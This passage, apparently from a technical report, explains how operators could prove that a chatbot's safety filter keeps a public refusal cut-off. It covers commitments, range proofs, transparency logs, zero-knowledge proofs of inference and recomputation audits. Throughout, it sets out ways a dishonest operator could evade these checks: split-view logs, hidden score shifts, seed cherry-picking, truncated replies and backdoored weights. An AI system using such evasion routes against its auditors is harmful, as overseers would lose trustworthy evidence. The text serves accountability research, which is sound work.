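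To publish a proof that anyone can check later, the operator replaces the verifier's random challenge with a hash of everything sent so far. If the hash leaves out part of the statement, a dishonest operator may be able to change that part afterwards. An earlier version of the Bulletproofs paper had a critical vulnerability in its description of this step. The hash should also cover the limit, the classifier's hash and the date, so that nobody can pass off an old proof as a new one.

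Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, compared the main types of range proof. These are their figures for a 32-bit range, much wider than a cut-off needs:

| Method | Size | Time to produce | Time to verify | What to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs | 610 bytes | 6.3 ms | 1.4 ms | Needs no trusted setup |
| Groth16, a general-purpose proof | 192 bytes | 31 ms | 4 ms | Needs a trusted setup |
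| HashWires | 231 bytes | 0.003 ms | 0.002 ms | A trusted party must create the commitment |
| ALS, based on lattices | 5,900 bytes | Not given | Not given | Probably resists quantum computers |

In a trusted setup, someone generates public values from a secret and must then destroy the secret, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. An operator that ran the setup for its own promise would be asking for the trust that the proof is supposed to replace. According to Stanford University's project page *Bulletproofs*, Bulletproofs take longer to verify than SNARKs, the family that includes Groth16. For a statement as small as a range, however, Christ and colleagues measured faster verification with Bulletproofs. All these overheads are trivial for a single cut-off, so an operator should choose a proof system based on whom the public would have to trust.

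HashWires suits an operator that already has an auditor. In the simplest version, the auditor reads t = 62, subtracts it from 100 to get 38, and hashes a secret random value 38 times in succession. The auditor signs the final result and gives the secret value to the operator, which publishes the value it gets after eight hashes. Anyone can hash this published value 30 more times and get the signed result, which shows that 100 − t is at least 30 and t is at most 70. The method needs the auditor because an operator that built its own chain could lie about where the chain started.

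### A public log of every change

A proof that the secret setting was within the limit in January doesn't show that it still is in June. To cover the whole period, the operator can enter each new setting in a transparency log, a public record that it can add to but can't remove anything from without being noticed.

The best-known example is Certificate Transparency. Web browsers use certificates to recognise genuine websites. In 2011 an intruder obtained false certificates for Google and other major sites. Google engineers then designed public logs of certificates, where website owners can look for any they didn't request.

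These logs use a Merkle tree, a structure that summarises any number of records in one hash. With four records, the log hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs:

- H₁₂ = Hash(Hash(record 1), Hash(record 2))
- H₃₄ = Hash(Hash(record 3), Hash(record 4))
- Root = Hash(H₁₂, H₃₄)

Changing any record would change the root. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of record 4 and H₁₂. The verifier hashes record 3, combines that hash with the two supplied values and checks that the result matches the published root. This is called an inclusion proof, and it stays short as the log grows. For a log with a million records, the proof contains about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

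A consistency proof shows that a newer version of a log contains every record in an older version, in the same order. Suppose the log had two records in January, so its root was H₁₂, and has four in June. The operator supplies H₃₄, and the verifier checks that H₁₂ and H₃₄ together give the June root. If the operator had deleted or rewritten record 1, it couldn't find a value that combined with H₁₂ to give the June root.

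Each record in our operator's log could contain a commitment to t, its range proof, the classifier's hash, the time the setting takes effect and the operator's signature. In the audit example, an engineer raised t to 0.74 for six hours on 14 March. The operator could not have produced a valid range proof for that setting, so it would have had to either log a visible breach or leave the change out of the log.

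The operator needs a fresh random r for every record. If the toy operator moved t from 5 to 6 but kept r at 4, its commitment would change from 16 to 9. Dividing 9 by 16 gives 2, which is g^1, so anyone could see that t had gone up by exactly one. When r does change, the operator can divide the two commitments and prove that the difference between the cut-offs is not negative. This shows, without revealing either cut-off, that the change made the filter stricter.

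The timing of records can also give away information. Gopalakrishna warns that a burst of proofs about trading limits would reveal that someone was trading. Similarly, attackers might infer from a burst of changes to a safety filter that the operator had found a weakness. The operator could publish a record every hour whether or not t had changed, so that outsiders could not tell which records reflected real changes.

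### Showing different logs to different people

A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show them to different people, which cryptographers call a split view. For example, regulators might see a log that records a breach on 14 March, while customers see one that records a compliant setting for that whole day. Both logs would pass every inclusion and consistency check, because those checks compare each log only with its own history.

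Regulators and customers could catch an operator showing them different versions of the log by comparing roots, but few customers would bother, so witnesses do it for them. A witness is an independent organisation that remembers the last root it saw from the log. When the operator publishes a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof is valid. The user's software rejects any root without enough witness signatures.

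Suppose there are seven witnesses and the software requires five signatures. Two conflicting roots would need ten signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. An operator could therefore maintain a split view only by corrupting at least three witnesses. Universities, regulators and rival AI companies would be reasonable witnesses, since they are unlikely to conspire. Signing takes little work, and witnesses learn nothing about t.

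Witnesses should also date their signatures. Otherwise the operator could keep showing customers last month's root, which would be genuine but omit the latest changes.

Witnesses don't judge the records they sign for. If the operator enters a false commitment, seven honest witnesses will help preserve it. Someone else has to read the log and check the range proofs, though free software could do this automatically.

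### Where the idea comes from

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposed using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to make decisions under secret rules accountable, well before anyone applied these methods to chatbots. The paper considered automated decisions such as choosing whom to audit for tax, where publishing the rule would help people evade it. An agency would publish a commitment to its rule in advance, then commitments to the data and outcome of each case. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed outcome. Citizens could then confirm that the agency had used the same rule for everyone, and a court could later order the agency to open the commitments.

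Kroll and colleagues wanted to establish procedural regularity, by which they meant that an agency applies a rule fixed in advance and doesn't single anyone out. They said a consistently applied rule can still be a bad one. They also pointed out that an agency can publish a commitment it cannot open, or destroy the key needed to open it. An overseer might then punish the agency and assume the worst about the missing contents.

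Other researchers have adapted the approach to state secrets. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system in which judges, police and companies publish commitments to surveillance orders and prove in zero knowledge that they have acted consistently. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* adds a record that nobody can back-date, and lets the rules themselves stay secret. Proving compliance with secret rules is harder than our operator's problem, because the limit of 0.7 is public. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, proposed building zero-knowledge compliance checks into the routine development and running of AI models.

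### Refusal Ledger

The proposal closest to the running example is Refusal Ledger, for which the vendor TheHiveryIQ filed a provisional patent application in July 2026. It combines a log of changes to refusal settings with proofs that the current setting is within public bounds.

Whenever somebody changes the policy, Refusal Ledger would log hashes of the old and new versions, who made the change and who authorised it. Whenever the AI system reads the setting, Refusal Ledger would publish a Pedersen commitment to the value and a SNARK showing that the value lies between a public minimum and maximum.

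According to TheHiveryIQ, the product's cryptographic core passes all 37 of its smoke tests (basic checks that software works), but no operator has connected it to a live system. The company reports that signing a record takes about 6 milliseconds and checking the signature takes 2.4 milliseconds, but it gives no time for producing the zero-knowledge proof. At its reported rate of 132 signatures per second, a chatbot that handled 10,000 requests a second would need about 76 copies of the program just to sign a record for each request. A large operator could afford that, and producing one proof per change of setting would cost far less.

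Some details of the design need work. Outsiders who can guess the rest of the policy file could work out the secret setting from a plain hash of the old or new policy, and the company doesn't mention adding a random number to prevent this. It signs records with a method designed to resist quantum computers, but a quantum computer could still break the binding of its Pedersen commitments. Outsiders verify the records with the company's own public key, and the company describes no independent witnesses to stop it from showing different records to different people.

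TheHiveryIQ claims that outsiders would no longer need to trust the operator, even though it acknowledges that the operator chooses its own bounds and that the ledger records changes but does not block them. The claim is too strong, for reasons that apply to any scheme of this kind.

### The committed setting and the running one

A range proof shows that the committed number lies within the limit, but not that the software uses that number. Our operator could commit to 0.62 every hour while running its servers at 0.9, and every proof would still be valid. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a more serious limitation than the resources the proofs require.

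The operator can narrow the gap with hardware attestation if the attested program that filters requests also creates the commitment. Gopalakrishna recommends linking the attestation and the proof in both directions, so that nobody can combine a genuine attestation with a proof from elsewhere. The attestation contains a hash of the commitment, and the challenge in the proof depends on a hash of the attestation. He tested this only with a simulated signing authority, which provides no actual security.

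An operator without special hardware can follow Kroll and colleagues and also commit to a record of what the filter did. Each hour, it could log the root of a Merkle tree containing every request's score and the filter's decision, with random numbers mixed in to hide them. An auditor who arrived in June could pick an hour in March and have the operator open that hour's records. If t was 0.62, the filter should have blocked every request that scored 0.62 or more and passed the rest. An operator that had set t to 0.9 would have needed to falsify thousands of records as it logged them, before it knew which hour the auditor would choose. The auditor could expose false scores by running the classifier again.

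### Changes that alter what the number means

An operator can keep t at 0.62, so that every range proof remains valid, and still weaken the filter by retraining the classifier to give lower scores.

Each log record therefore has to commit to the classifier as well as t. A plain hash is usually enough for a file that large, but if the classifier is public, anyone could identify it by hashing the likely candidates. An operator that wants to keep its choice secret needs to add a random number here too. The record also has to commit to the code that prepares each request for scoring, because cutting long messages short or skipping some languages could lower scores without changing the classifier.

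These commitments reveal that something has changed, but not whether the new version is worse. To check that, the operator could commit to a fixed set of dangerous requests and have an auditor run each new classifier on it before release. A zero-knowledge proof of the classifier's whole computation could in principle replace the auditor, but it would cost much more. Balan and colleagues note that proofs about separate stages of an AI system give strong assurance only if cryptography also links them, proving that they all concern the same model. In 2025 they knew of no system that had done this from training data to final answer.

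Some settings bypass the cut-off. The flag that switched off Anthropic's biological weapons filters for contractors would not have appeared in a log of cut-offs. So the operator would also have to commit to its routing rules and its list of exempt customers. It could keep the customers' names secret and use another range proof to show that there are, say, fewer than 50 of them.

### Limits the operator can move

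The operator also chooses the limit. It could promise that t will never exceed 0.99 and prove it every hour, while the filter blocked almost nothing. Establishing that 0.7 is strict enough requires tests of how the system behaves, because no proof about t can show it.

The log can at least stop the operator from changing the limit secretly. The operator would log the limit and the products it covers in a signed record, and verifiers would check each range proof against the limit in force at the time. If the operator had promised 90 days' notice before loosening the limit, verifiers could reject any proof that used a higher limit less than 90 days after the operator logged that higher limit.

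### Changes that nobody logs

If an engineer raises t by hand and tells nobody, the log won't show the change. A ledger that monitors the operator's configuration system would miss a change made directly on a server, or a second group of servers that the system doesn't manage.

Hourly records make an omission harder to pass off as an oversight. A missing hour would be obvious, and each record could include the sentence "this setting applied on every server covered by the promise since the previous record". To hide a six-hour breach at 0.74, the operator would have to sign six false statements, which a court could compare with the server logs. But the operator has to check its servers automatically before signing, or an honest company will make false statements whenever an engineer forgets to report a change.

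## Zero-knowledge proofs that a committed model gave an answer

A range proof shows that a hidden cut-off is within the limit, but not that the filter used it or which classifier produced the scores. To show both with cryptography alone, the operator has to prove the filter's whole calculation. It first commits to the classifier's weights. For any later request, it can prove that the committed classifier, run on that request, gave the score that decided whether the request got through.

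This is a proof of inference, "inference" being the usual word for running a trained model. The operator proves that

y = F(W, x, r)

where F is the model's public procedure, W is its weights, x is the input and y is the output. A chatbot chooses among likely words at random, and r is the random number behind those choices. A classifier doesn't need r, because it should always give the same text the same score. The public has a commitment to W but never sees W.

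Our operator could add a final step that compares the score with its committed cut-off. A user whose request got through would then know that the January classifier had scored it below a cut-off of at most 0.7, without learning the exact score or cut-off. The obstacle is the amount of arithmetic. A classifier with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications per token it reads, and a verifier shouldn't have to repeat them.

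### Turning the model into whole numbers

Models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the two 4s are added first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs change the order depending on how many requests they are handling, so the same model can give slightly different results for the same request. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that one changed word choice then changes every later one.

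A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, so the operator replaces the model with a whole-number version. In Sable, a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai, every weight becomes a whole number from −127 to 127 with a public scale. With a scale of 1/128, for example, a weight of 0.82 becomes 105, which represents 0.8203. Public rules also determine every rounding.

Proof systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime number, as the commitment example did with 23. Sable's prime is 2,130,706,433, small enough for fast calculation. A result larger than the prime wraps round to a smaller number, which a dishonest operator could use to pass off a false result. Sable therefore proves that the intermediate results stay within limits that rule out wrapping. For example, a sum of 32,768 products of weights and inputs can't exceed about 529 million, which is below the prime.

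### Proving a long sum with sumcheck

Most of a model's computation is multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund and three colleagues published in 1992, lets an operator prove such a sum to a verifier who does very little of the computation.

Suppose the weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the inputs are 2, 1, 1 and 3. The sum is

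1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 19

The verifier knows the inputs but has only a commitment to the weights. The two sides repeatedly fold each list to half its length, using a random number r:

folded list = first half + r × (second half − first half)

1. The operator claims that the sum is 19. It sends the formula g(r) = 4 + 9r + 2r², which gives the corresponding sum for the folded lists, whatever r is.
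2. Folding with r = 0 leaves the first half of each list, and r = 1 leaves the second half. The verifier therefore checks that g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 15 = 19.
3. The verifier picks r at random, say 5. The weights fold to 11 and 12, and the inputs to −3 and 11. The operator now has to prove that their sum is g(5), which is 99.
4. For the next fold, the operator sends h(s) = −33 + 151s + 14s². The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = −33 + 132 = 99, and picks s = 2.
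5. The weights have now folded to 13 and the inputs to 25. The verifier calculates the 25 itself, and the operator uses the commitment to prove the 13. The verifier checks that 13 × 25 equals h(2), which is 325.

An operator that claimed 20 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 4 + 10r + 2r². With r = 5, this gives 104, but the true sum of the folded lists is 99, so the operator must now defend another false claim. After the last fold, only one multiplication remains, and the verifier can see that it is wrong. The operator avoids detection only if the verifier picks a number for which the false and true formulas agree. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of r, and Sable draws its random numbers from about 2^124 possibilities.

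A list of a million entries takes only 20 folds. To check the product of two large matrices, the verifier picks a random combination of rows and columns, which reduces the product to one sum like this. Proving the product correct then takes far fewer steps than calculating it. The operator works backwards through the model, turning a claim about each layer's output into a claim about its input, until it reaches the request. As with range proofs, a hash can replace the verifier's random choices, so anyone can check the proof later.

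This basic protocol is not zero-knowledge. In the example, the verifier knows the inputs, so g(0) = 4 reveals that twice the first weight plus the second equals 4. To hide the weights, the operator has to mask what it sends with random values, which makes the proof more complicated.

### Lookup tables for the other steps

Sumcheck handles addition and multiplication, but a model also rounds numbers, calculates exponentials and applies other nonlinear functions. For these steps, proof systems use public tables that list every permitted input with its output. The operator proves that every pair it used is in the corresponding table.

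A common method is LogUp, which Ulrich Haböck published in 2022. It gives each pair a code number. Suppose the table contains the codes 3, 5 and 8, and the model used 5 twice and 8 once. The operator commits to these counts (0, 2 and 1), and the verifier then picks a random number Z and checks that

1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 8) = 0/(Z − 3) + 2/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 8)

If Z is 10, both sides equal 0.9. If the operator had replaced one of the 5s with a 6, which isn't in the table, the left side would be 0.95. With that 6, the two sides would match for only a few values of Z, whatever counts the operator had committed to.

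Rounding works similarly. To prove that 37 ÷ 8 rounds to 5, the operator calculates 37 + 4 − 8 × 5 = 1 and shows that the result is in a table of the numbers from 0 to 7. If it claimed the answer was 4, the result would be 9, which is not in the table.

Wrapping could also hide a false entry from this check. If an operator used the entry a number of times exactly equal to the prime, its contributions would add up to zero. Sable needs about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens, over 300 times its prime, so it proves them in batches of about a billion.

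The operator also mustn't be free to choose the tables. In the running example, a table that turned every high score into a low one would disable the filter without changing the committed weights. Solberg's design therefore requires a registry that publishes a fingerprint of the tables alongside the commitment to the weights. Anyone can recalculate both if the model is open, but an auditor would have to check them if it is secret.

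### Proved benchmark scores and zkLLM

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs of inference to verify the test scores of models with secret weights. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover.) The developer runs the model on a public test set and proves that the model produced each answer. Each proof includes a hash of the weights. A customer who later doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that a model with the same hash produced it.

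They demonstrated this on small models, including image classifiers and a GPT-2-style language model, which needed a separate proof for each token. Because producing the proofs was slow, they suggested a "predict, then prove" approach, in which the user gets the answer immediately and the proof later. With a safety filter, a failed proof would therefore give evidence of a breach only after the dangerous answer had gone out.

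A developer can publish every answer with its proof, or add another proof that reveals only the overall score. South and colleagues note that publishing all the answers lets others look for problems that don't show in the score, such as a face recognition system that works better on white men. Similarly, a classifier with a proved block rate of 95% on a refusal test could still miss half the questions about chemistry.

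These proofs help with secret test questions. An auditor can wait to reveal the questions until the operator has committed to its weights, when it is too late to train the model on them. The auditor needs new questions for the next version.

Also in 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published zkLLM, which combined sumcheck with lookup tables and a special method for attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to earlier ones. According to Solberg, zkLLM could prove one run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *NanoZK* (2026) instead proves a model layer by layer. Like Bulletproofs, it needs no trusted setup but isn't secure against a large quantum computer.

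### Sable and FlashProve

Two systems from late 2026 are fast enough to prove answers from large models on a single GPU. Solberg built Sable for open models. FlashProve comes from Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, who announced it in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). FlashProve hides the weights, so it could also work for secret models.

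The figures for Sable in the table are Solberg's. Those for FlashProve come mainly from Anthropic's own measurements, as reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 17 billion |
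| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or about 44 a second | About 110 tokens a second |
| Longest text tested | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times as long | 72 to 94 times the GPU time |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB | About 19 MB |
| Time to check it on one processor core or thread | 19 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
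| What a proof covers by default | Every token of the reply | One token |

The multiples in the table are not directly comparable because they use different baselines. Solberg compared Sable with his own software for running the whole-number model, which takes 2.7 times as long to read a prompt as a widely used 8-bit alternative. Proving would take more than 100 times as long as running the model with that alternative. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a standard program for serving models.

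Even so, progress has been fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

FlashProve's default proof shows only that the committed model would choose a particular next token after a given text. An optional mode covers every token in a reply, but its test is looser than requiring each token to be the model's first choice. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that somebody has cut short. He is describing a rival system, but Infobae and Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, also report that FlashProve doesn't cover random sampling, and that the main tests proved one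 token per request.

Both gaps matter in a refusal test. Suppose a chatbot answers a dangerous question 30% of the time. An operator that controlled the random choices could draw three replies and submit any refusal among them, which would cut the apparent answer rate to 2.7%. It could also take a reply that apologised and then answered the question, and submit only the apology. Sable prevents this truncation by proving that the reply ended where the model's stopping rule required. It makes choosing among replies much harder by deriving r partly from a random number that the verifier supplies. An operator could still ignore requests until it received a number that produced the reply it wanted, so the verifier has to count the requests that go unanswered.

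These gaps matter less for a classifier that gives its verdict in a single token, such as "safe" or "unsafe", because a one-token proof covers the whole verdict. To enforce a cut-off, the proof would have to compare that token's probability with t. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their weights for each token, so it can't yet do this for a model like Llama Guard 3.

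### How far to trust the software

Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which gave the same result as the fast one on every test proof. But Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Ticong notes that Anthropic describes the published code as an unmaintained research artefact and has announced no plans to build it into Claude.

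Small errors in such systems can be serious. Solberg tested Sable with forged proofs, including one that exploited wrapping to change every token that a small test model generated. Sable rejected it, but would have accepted it if one of Sable's rules had been written slightly differently. Anyone relying on these proofs to check whether an operator keeps a public promise would want several independent reviews of the code first.

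Attestable, a company that announced $20 million in seed funding in August 2026, wrote that it had solved the problem of practical zero-knowledge proofs. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the company labels its benchmarks alpha results and limits texts to 16,000 tokens. Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model from FlashProve's. According to Infobae, it had not published its code by early November. Until it does, outsiders cannot reproduce those speeds.

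*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to prove that a committed model gave a reply, even when the model uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, random sampling and a hidden system prompt. That would remove some of the main limitations of both systems. But a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and part of the argument that the method is zero-knowledge has not been proved.

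### What it would cost to prove a refusal floor

Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token exchange with the 32-billion-parameter model at 6.4 cents, using public GPU prices. An audit of 500 questions would therefore cost

500 × $0.064 = $32

and would take one GPU about 13 hours. Most test questions and refusals are much shorter than 4,096 tokens, so the real cost would probably be lower, though short texts use the GPU less efficiently. This is trivial beside the $300,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for even a limited audit. The money would buy evidence that one committed model had written all 500 replies, which people would still have to grade.

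Proving only the classifier would be cheaper. Nobody has published a Sable measurement for an 8-billion-parameter classifier, but the two 32-billion-parameter models that Solberg tested took 92.5 and 121.8 seconds for 4,096 tokens. Dividing by four, because the classifier is a quarter of the size, gives a rough estimate of 23 to 30 seconds and about 1.6 to 2.1 cents. The true figures could be higher, because some of the work doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of parameters.

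At that speed, an operator can't prove every answer. A chatbot that handled 10,000 such requests a second would need between 230,000 and 300,000 GPUs just for the proofs. The operator could instead prove the answer to one randomly chosen request per second, which would take 23 to 30 GPUs and cost between $1,400 and $1,800 a day.

Such spot checks could be effective if the operator had to log a commitment to each request and decision before learning which ones it would have to prove. If it sent 1% of requests to a weaker classifier, 299 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one diverted request. At one check a second, they would take about five minutes. The operator could not prove its decision on a diverted request unless the January classifier happened to give the same one. Verifiers would have to treat a missing proof as a failure.

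As in an audit, somebody has to compare the log with billing totals to find missing requests. Both Sable and FlashProve also require the verifier to have the text of the request, so a regulator that chose requests at random would read strangers' conversations. Users could check their own requests instead, but those who get dangerous answers have no reason to.

### The proved model has to be the one in service

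A proof about the whole-number model does not cover the floating-point model it came from. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions have the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. On two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The refusal rate could change by more or less than that, so a tester should measure it on the whole-number version.

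If an operator served the original model and kept a whole-number copy for proofs, the copy's outputs would often differ from the replies users received. According to Solberg, FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick makes a different first choice from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If these differences were independent across positions, a 100-token reply would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching at every position, even at the lower rate. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. FlashProve's looser test allows for such differences, but it may also accept replies from a slightly different model.

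The straightforward solution is to serve the whole-number version, which doesn't have to be slow. Solberg's software generated text slightly faster than a standard 8-bit version when handling one request, and at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed when handling 32 together. An operator could make this change more easily to a classifier than to its chatbot, because customers never read the classifier's output and a tester can measure any loss of accuracy directly.

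Sable's calculation is undefined if certain intermediate numbers leave their permitted range, so even an honest operator may be unable to produce a proof for some inputs. This didn't happen in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences that Solberg designed to cause trouble. But someone who knew the weights could search for an input that caused it, and a dishonest operator could use such an error as an excuse for not providing a proof. A safety filter should block any request for which the calculation fails.

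The statement being proved must also cover the system prompt. Sable requires the verifier to see all the text the model read, including any instructions the operator added. Otherwise the operator could lower the scores by adding hidden text to each request, and the proofs would still be valid. An operator that wants to keep its prompt secret should at least commit to it, so that everyone knows the same prompt is used for every request.

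### Secrets that wear away

Sable commits to the weights once and reveals a small random part of the encoded weights in each proof. The encoding doubles the amount of data, so any half of it is enough to reconstruct the rest. After T proofs, a verifier who kept them all would have, on average, a fraction

1 − e^(−153T / 2^22)

of the encoded data. This reaches one half after about 19,000 proofs. A 500-question audit would reveal only 1.8%, but the proofs also disclose some of the model's internal calculations. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

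FlashProve's commitment hides the weights but can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests, or about 16.5 million requests in batches of 24. At one spot check per second, a commitment would last more than six months. But a service that proved 10,000 requests a second would use it up in under half an hour, which is less than the roughly 39 minutes it takes to prepare a new one. The operator could also substitute different weights at each renewal, so verifiers should ask for evidence that the old and new commitments contain the same model.

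Outsiders can still learn some things about the model. FlashProve reveals its architecture, and according to Infobae, Anthropic has warned that the time taken to produce a proof could leak information about the weights. An operator can reduce the timing risk by releasing proofs on a fixed schedule.

### True proofs about bad models

A proof covers only the answers that the operator generates proofs for. It can't rule out that the operator runs a second service without a filter, or that an engineer let a particular customer skip the classifier.

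A proof of inference rules out a secret change of classifier in the traffic it covers, which neither a range proof nor a good test result can do. But the operator can also give valid proofs of the scores from a classifier that blocks nothing, or from one with a backdoor. The proof shows that the operator ran the committed weights exactly, and a backdoor is part of those weights.

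## Checking answers by recomputation and signed records

A verifier who holds the model's weights can check an answer without a mathematical proof by running the model again on the same input and comparing the outputs. Checking every answer this way would take a lot of computing power, so practical schemes recompute only a random sample of the operator's records.

### One cycle, from logging to comparison

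In the running example, a cycle could work as follows:

1. The operator publishes the hash of its classifier and a commitment to its cut-off.
2. For each request, the operator logs the text, the score and the decision. It signs a commitment to this record and enters it in a public log.
3. At the end of each hour, the verifier draws a random number that determines which records to check.
4. The operator opens those records. The verifier confirms that they match the commitments, runs the classifier on each request and compares the scores.
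5. The verifier reports a failure if a score differs too much, if a request that should have been blocked got through, or if the operator can't open a record.

If the operator knew in advance which requests would be checked, it could run the promised classifier on those alone. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) therefore has the operator commit before the verifier asks anything. The operator commits to "features", which are patterns that a separate tool extracts from a language model's internal calculations. The scheme adds 18.5% to the server's work when it handles one request at a time, but at most 2.1% when it handles 32 together.

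If the verifier recomputes each answer with probability s, and the operator cheated on c answers, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s)^c

| Share recomputed | 10 dishonest answers | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

In the audit example, 212 requests that the filter should have blocked got through on 14 March. Suppose the operator had falsified the scores for those requests, so that a search of the logs found nothing. A random 1% sample of all records, chosen for recomputation, would have an 88% chance of including at least one of the 212. A 0.1% sample would have a 19% chance, still enough to deter an operator that stood to gain $5 million by cheating and lose $50 million if caught. But an engineer who let one customer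 skip the classifier for ten requests would probably escape even the 1% check.

Recomputing a chatbot's reply is faster than generating it. The chatbot has to generate tokens one at a time, but a verifier already has the finished text and can process all the tokens in one pass. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put the speedup at three to five times in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on text from untrusted computers, claims that its checks run up to 100 times faster than generation.

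### Why honest answers differ

An honest operator and an honest verifier who run the same computation often get slightly different numbers. Rounding depends on the order of the additions, and that order changes with the batch, which is the group of requests a GPU handles together. In mixture-of-experts models, other people's requests can have a larger effect, because each "expert" part of the model has limited capacity and a busy batch can push a token to a different expert. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that sent one prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, with random word choice switched off, and got 80 different replies.

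Specially written software can remove much of this variation if both sides use the same hardware and program, and the verifier can then require an exact match. This is realistic for a small classifier running on one type of GPU, but harder for a chatbot running on several types.

If recomputation doesn't reproduce scores exactly, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and the operator could hide a change within them. Suppose honest scores rarely differ by more than 0.001, and the verifier accepts differences up to 0.005 to avoid false alarms. The operator could subtract 0.004 from every score and pass nearly every comparison. With the threshold t at 0.7, its filter would behave as if t were 0.704. A verifier could detect this by averaging the differences over 100 requests, because honest errors would mostly cancel out and leave the deliberate shift. Even if nobody noticed, the public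 would lose very little. A chatbot has no single score that limits the harm in this way.

### Comparing a chatbot's words

Chatbots also use randomness to choose words, so Karvonen and colleagues have both sides generate the same random numbers from a shared "seed". The model gives each possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total.

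Suppose the model scores "cannot" at 5.0 and "can" at 4.6, and the seed adds 0.2 to the first and 0.3 to the second. "Cannot" has the higher total, 5.2 to 4.9, so the model outputs it. On the verifier's GPU, the model's scores might be 4.98 and 4.61. The totals would then be 5.18 and 4.91, and the output would still be "cannot". If the operator's reply contained "can" instead, the verifier would record a gap of 0.27. Token-DiFR averages such gaps over many tokens.

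Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. Token-DiFR almost always detected 4-bit compression of a model's weights within 300 tokens, but needed about 1,000 to 5,000 to detect milder compression of the model's working memory. When the honest baseline mixed several types of hardware, the standard version could not reliably detect two of the smallest changes to one model: a slight increase in randomness and a bug affecting 1% of tokens. Weighting rare large gaps more heavily restored detection.

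Operators would make most of these changes to save money. A change that weakened refusals could be harder to find, because the model might give the same answers as before on every harmless subject. A verifier concerned about refusals should therefore sample requests on dangerous subjects more heavily.

Without a shared seed, a verifier can still measure how likely the reply's tokens are, on average, under the promised model. Detecting changes such as compression this way takes roughly five to ten times as many samples as with a shared seed. The check is also easy to defeat. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the randomness of a compressed model until its average matched the original model's, and detection fell almost to chance.

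A user of an open model can avoid needing a seed by asking for replies with no randomness. But a dishonest provider could use the promised model only for those requests.

### Fingerprints of the calculation

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that compares part of the model's internal calculation instead of its words. For every 32 new tokens, the operator saves the 128 largest values from the model's last layer in a 258-byte record, because rounding disturbs the largest values least. The verifier recomputes these values and allows up to 38 of them to differ in rough size.

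In the main tests across different hardware and software, honest runs differed in at most 28 of the 128 values. When Ong and colleagues secretly added an instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 differed. TOPLOC made no errors in their experiments, but they expect smaller prompt edits and slight retraining to be much harder to detect. *INTELLECT-2* used TOPLOC in practice, rewarding computers for valid batches of text and penalising them for invalid ones.

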